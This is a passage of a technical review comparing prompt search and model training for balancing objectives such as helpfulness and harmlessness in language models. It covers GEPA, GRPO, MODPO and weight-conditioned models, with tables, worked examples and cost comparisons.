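Selection can only choose among prompts the language model generates, so it will miss the best compromise if the model never generates it. Nobody knows the true front over all possible prompts, so nobody can measure how far a search falls short of it. The bound of Li and colleagues covers only the prompts in its candidate list, and Jiang and colleagues describe their archive as a small set of observed trade-offs, which does not approximate the global front. Selection may still work well in practice if few choices matter. According to *SAGE*, the effective choices are which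 instructions to include, how to arrange them and which examples to give. If that is right, a few hundred candidates can cover most of the useful variety.

Each added objective also makes dominance less informative, as it does for ParetoPrompt. If 20 prompts have independent random scores, the first layer contains on average 3.6 of them with two objectives, 7.3 with three, 11.0 with four and 14.2 with five. With four or more objectives, an NSGA-II search that keeps ten of the 20 would therefore usually fill all ten places from the first layer. It would choose among those prompts by crowding distance, which favours prompts that differ from the others, whether or not they are good. A developer can avoid some of this problem by setting minimum levels for the less important objectives and using dominance to compare prompts only on the rest.

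## Changing the parameters, the prompt or both

A selection search runs every prompt on the same fixed model. A developer who can also train that model may spend the budget on its parameters, its prompt or both. Nearly all the evidence on this choice comes from tasks with a single score, so it is more informative about cost and accuracy than about trade-offs between objectives.

### GEPA and reinforcement learning

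The best-known comparison comes from Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*. GEPA is a prompt search that works in rounds:

1. It picks a prompt from its pool and runs it on a few training examples. It records the model's reasoning and outputs, along with any text from the grader, such as a compiler's error message.
2. A language model reads this record, works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
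3. If the new prompt scores higher on the same examples, it joins the pool, and GEPA scores it on a separate set of selection examples.

The choice in step 1 depends on which prompts are best on particular examples. Suppose the pool contains three prompts with these scores:

| Prompt | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.70 |
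| Q | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| R | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.60 |

GEPA picks among the prompts that have the top score on at least one example, in proportion to how many examples they lead. It therefore picks P three times in four and Q one time in four. It never picks R, although R has the same average as Q, because P scores higher than R on every example. Q is worth revising because it gets example 4 right, which the others get wrong. On four tasks, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points for always revising the prompt with the highest average.

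Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several replies to the same question and makes the above-average ones more likely. Both started from Qwen3-8B, and GRPO had 24,000 trials per task.

| Task | Start | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
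| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private information) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA scored higher than GRPO on five of the six tasks with about a sixth of the trials, although two of its leads were under three points. GRPO scored higher on AIME-2025, which has only 30 problems. GRPO trained small adapters in this comparison, but training all the parameters gave a similar result.

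The comparison depends on the budget and on how well the reinforcement learning is set up. Agrawal and colleagues note that recent work with GRPO typically uses up to hundreds of thousands of trials. In *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs*, Ziems, Soylu and colleagues (2025) also trained Qwen3-8B on HoVer, using a different system, a different scoring rule and about 36,000 trials. GRPO raised the score from 60.6 to 71.0, while the prompt search method MIPROv2 raised it to 69.3.

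GEPA (short for "Genetic-Pareto") builds its Pareto front over examples, each with one score, so despite its name it does not search for trade-offs between objectives. If the columns in the table above were helpfulness and harmlessness, GEPA's selection rule would discard a compromise such as prompt C from the earlier three-prompt example, because C is best on neither objective.

A single score can also hide a trade-off. PUPA's score combines the quality of the reply with the amount of private information leaked, so GEPA's 11-point gain could mean that both improved or that one improved at the other's expense. The results show that a prompt search can change a model's behaviour substantially with few trials, but not that prompts can cover a Pareto front as well as a set of models trained with different objective weights can.

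### Tuning prompts and parameters together

Soylu, Potts and Khattab (2024) ran an early test of the combination in *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization*. They alternated between searching for good worked examples to put in the prompt and fine-tuning the model on its own correct outputs. Some combination of the two gave the best result for seven of nine model-task pairs.

The order of prompt search and fine-tuning affected accuracy. In classifying iris flowers, prompt search raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy to 79.3%, fine-tuning then cut it to 44.0%, and a second prompt search brought it back to 79.3%. The other two models followed the same pattern. The test set had only 50 flowers, so the exact figures are uncertain, but drops this large suggest that developers should search for a prompt again after fine-tuning.

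Ziems and colleagues ran MIPROv2 first and then trained with GRPO using the resulting prompts. Averaged over three tasks and two 8-billion-parameter models, the scores were:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| No tuning | 66.3 |
| Prompt search | 70.0 |
| GRPO | 71.2 |
| Prompt search, then GRPO | 73.4 |

The combination was best in four of the six cases, tied in one and was worse than GRPO alone in one. GRPO took an average of 18.7 hours on two GPUs, while prompt search took 1.4 hours on one. GRPO alone scored 1.2 points higher than prompt search but used about 27 times as much computing time.

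One reason to search for a prompt first is that reinforcement learning needs some successes to learn from. *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025) argues that GRPO mostly reweights what a model can already do, because its objective has the same kind of exponential solution as the one behind DPO. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and the starting model is correct with probability $Q$, the best policy is correct with probability

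$$\frac{Q\,e^{1/\beta}}{Q\,e^{1/\beta}+1-Q}.$$

With $\beta=0.2$, a model that starts at 0.1% can reach 13%, while one that starts at 1% can reach 60%. A model that starts at zero stays there. A prompt that raises the starting rate from 0.1% to 1% can therefore greatly increase the rate reached after training. It also speeds up training, because the chance of seeing at least one correct answer in 12 attempts at a question rises from about 1% to 11%.

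Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, observed this effect when training a model to find a path between two points in a network, a task it almost never solved at the start. Reinforcement learning alone made almost no progress for about 250 steps. When they alternated reinforcement learning with GEPA, the reward began to rise after about 50 steps. Their method evolves a small set of prompts, trains the model for six steps on replies to those prompts, and then evolves the prompts again.

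How much the parameters and the prompt each contribute depends on the task. On a hard version of HoVer, the trained model scored 21.2% with its evolved prompt and 11.6% with the original prompt, while the untrained model scored 10.6% with the evolved prompt. On mathematics, almost all of the gain came from the parameters. At the same reward, the combined method also reduced the model's KL divergence from the starting model by up to 70%. This may appeal to someone who uses a drift penalty to preserve a model's other abilities, but the prompt also changes the replies, so the total drift has to be measured with the prompt in place.

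The combination also works on larger models. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, used it on DeepSeek-v3.1, which has 671 billion parameters. After training on competition problems, the model solved 45.1% of a harder set, compared with 38.8% after reinforcement learning alone. Because the model changes every round, a prompt's old scores soon go out of date. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare prompts only with others from the same round and use the results to update a skill rating for each prompt.

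Better prompts do not always lead to a better trained model. *P^2O* (2026) trains a model to reproduce, without the prompt, what it does with the prompt. Using a stronger language model to write the prompts raised the prompted model's scores, but the trained model scored 6.3 points lower. The paper attributes this to the prompts drawing out reasoning too far from what the model could produce unaided, so less of the gain remained once the prompt was removed.

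None of these studies combined prompt search with training on several separately weighted objectives. They support the claim that the two approaches can be used together, but no one has yet tested whether the gains from MODPO and a multi-objective prompt search would add up.

### Models that read the weights from the prompt

Instead of training a separate model for each weight vector, a developer can write the weights into the prompt and train one model to follow them. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, call their version MO-ODPO. Each training step goes as follows:

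1. Draw a random weight vector, such as 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, and write it in front of the user's input.
2. Sample two replies from the current model.
3. Score both replies with a reward model for each objective, and combine the scores using the weights.
4. Treat the reply with the higher total as the winner, and take an ordinary DPO step.

Suppose one reply scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, and the other scores 0.4 and 0.9. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the first reply wins by 0.78 to 0.50. With the weights swapped, it loses by 0.42 to 0.80. The same two replies therefore train the model in opposite directions depending on the weights in the prompt, which is how it learns to follow the weights. Unlike MODPO, the method has no margin, so the size of the difference between the totals doesn't affect the step.

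Gupta and colleagues tested MO-ODPO on two small versions of Google's PaLM 2. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and on summaries of Reddit posts, its Pareto front dominated those of rewarded soups and of two other methods, which put weights or target scores in the prompt. Averaging the parameters of specialists trained with online DPO gave higher scores on each single objective but worse compromises between objectives. The experiments did not compare MO-ODPO with MODPO.

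The results depended on the weights drawn in training. On Anthropic's data, drawing mostly extreme weights produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but not a mix of the two. On the summaries, drawing mostly balanced weights produced a model that gave similar replies whatever the weights. Lee and colleagues could not get MO-ODPO to produce a wide front on LLaMA-2-7B, though they trained only adapters and used a smaller model.

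Their own method, MAESTRO, adjusts the choice of weights during training. It draws them from a Dirichlet distribution, which has one parameter $\alpha_i$ for each objective. Raising $\alpha_i$ makes weight vectors that favour objective $i$ more common. Before each reinforcement learning step, the method updates

$$\alpha_i\leftarrow\alpha_i\,e^{-\eta g_i},$$

where $g_i$ estimates how fast the model's average weighted reward would rise if $\alpha_i$ increased, and $\eta$ sets the speed. If favouring harmlessness would lower the reward, $g_i$ is negative and harmlessness gets more weight in the next batch. Training therefore concentrates on the trade-offs the model handles worst.

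For harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, MAESTRO reached a hypervolume of 10.59, compared with 9.48 for Bone Soups and 8.79 for rewarded soups. It also matched or beat separately trained MORLHF models. On summaries, its lead over Bone Soups was negligible (1.478 against 1.470), because the two objectives hardly conflicted.

A model like this makes prompt search much easier. With two objectives, the operator chooses only one number, because the weights add up to one. Steps of 0.1 give 11 settings for two objectives, 66 for three and 286 for four. If harmlessness rises steadily with its weight, an operator who needs a minimum level can find the right setting in at most four tests by halving the remaining range each time, which isn't possible with ordinary prompts because they have no such order.

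This works only because of the training. When Lee and colleagues gave the same instructions, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", to the model before this training, its replies barely changed. A model trained on a different pair of objectives covered a range four to five times as wide. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that even after training, the weights influence the reply but do not guarantee a particular score. An operator therefore still has to measure the results.

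*Preference Orchestrator* (2025) infers suitable weights from each input, so nobody has to choose them. That could make an assistant more cautious about dangerous questions, but it doesn't help two users who want different trade-offs on the same question.

### Choosing an approach

No published experiment appears to compare MODPO, or a similar method, with an automated prompt search on the same model and objectives. Lee and colleagues came closest when they tested the model before training, but they used a fixed template and did not search for a better one. A fair comparison would use the same reward models for both approaches, grade the replies with different reward models, and report drift as well as reward. Until someone runs one, the choice has to rest mainly on practical differences.

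| | MODPO | Model that reads the weights | Prompt search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Parameters and gradients | The same for training, then text only | Text only |
| Cost of a new trade-off | Another training run | Almost none | None if the search has already found a suitable prompt, otherwise more search |
| Reach | Behaviour that training can bring out | The same, but one model has to serve every weighting | Behaviour that the fixed model shows for some prompt |
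| Switching between users | Load another model | Change the numbers | Change the prompt |
| When the model is replaced | Train again | Train again | Test the prompt again, and perhaps repeat the search |

Prompt search is usually the best place to start. It needs only text access to the model, and it takes little compute to find out whether a prompt alone can produce an acceptable trade-off. MO-CAPO or a similar method can then find a whole Pareto front in one search.

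A long prompt also adds to the cost of every call, because the model processes it each time, whereas a MODPO model adds no such cost once it is trained. Singhal and colleagues found that TextGrad's prompts grew to as much as 14.7 times their original length, compared with 4.7 times for PrefPO. At the input price from the MO-CAPO experiments, an extra 1,000 tokens adds 80 dollars per million calls.

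Training makes more sense when no prompt gives an acceptable result. MODPO suits a developer who needs one or a few fixed trade-offs and already has human comparisons. When many users have different preferences, a model that takes the preference weights as input is more practical.

Prompts have an advantage over parameter changes when the model is replaced. Agrawal and colleagues took prompts that GEPA had optimised for Qwen3-8B and used them unchanged on GPT-4.1 Mini. The average score over the six tasks rose from 53.0 to 62.0, about three quarters of the gain from optimising for GPT-4.1 Mini directly. But the benefit was uneven. On LiveBench-Math, the transferred prompts gained only 1.1 points, compared with 5.9 for prompts optimised on GPT-4.1 Mini.

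Prompts that contain general advice probably transfer better than those that record specific cases. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), a GEPA prompt for a coding agent grew from 5 lines to 103 after one set of tasks and 195 after another, mostly by adding lessons about individual tasks. The prompt from the first set made the agent worse on later tasks. MODPO's trained parameters cannot move to a different model, but the human comparisons and reward models can be reused to train the new one.
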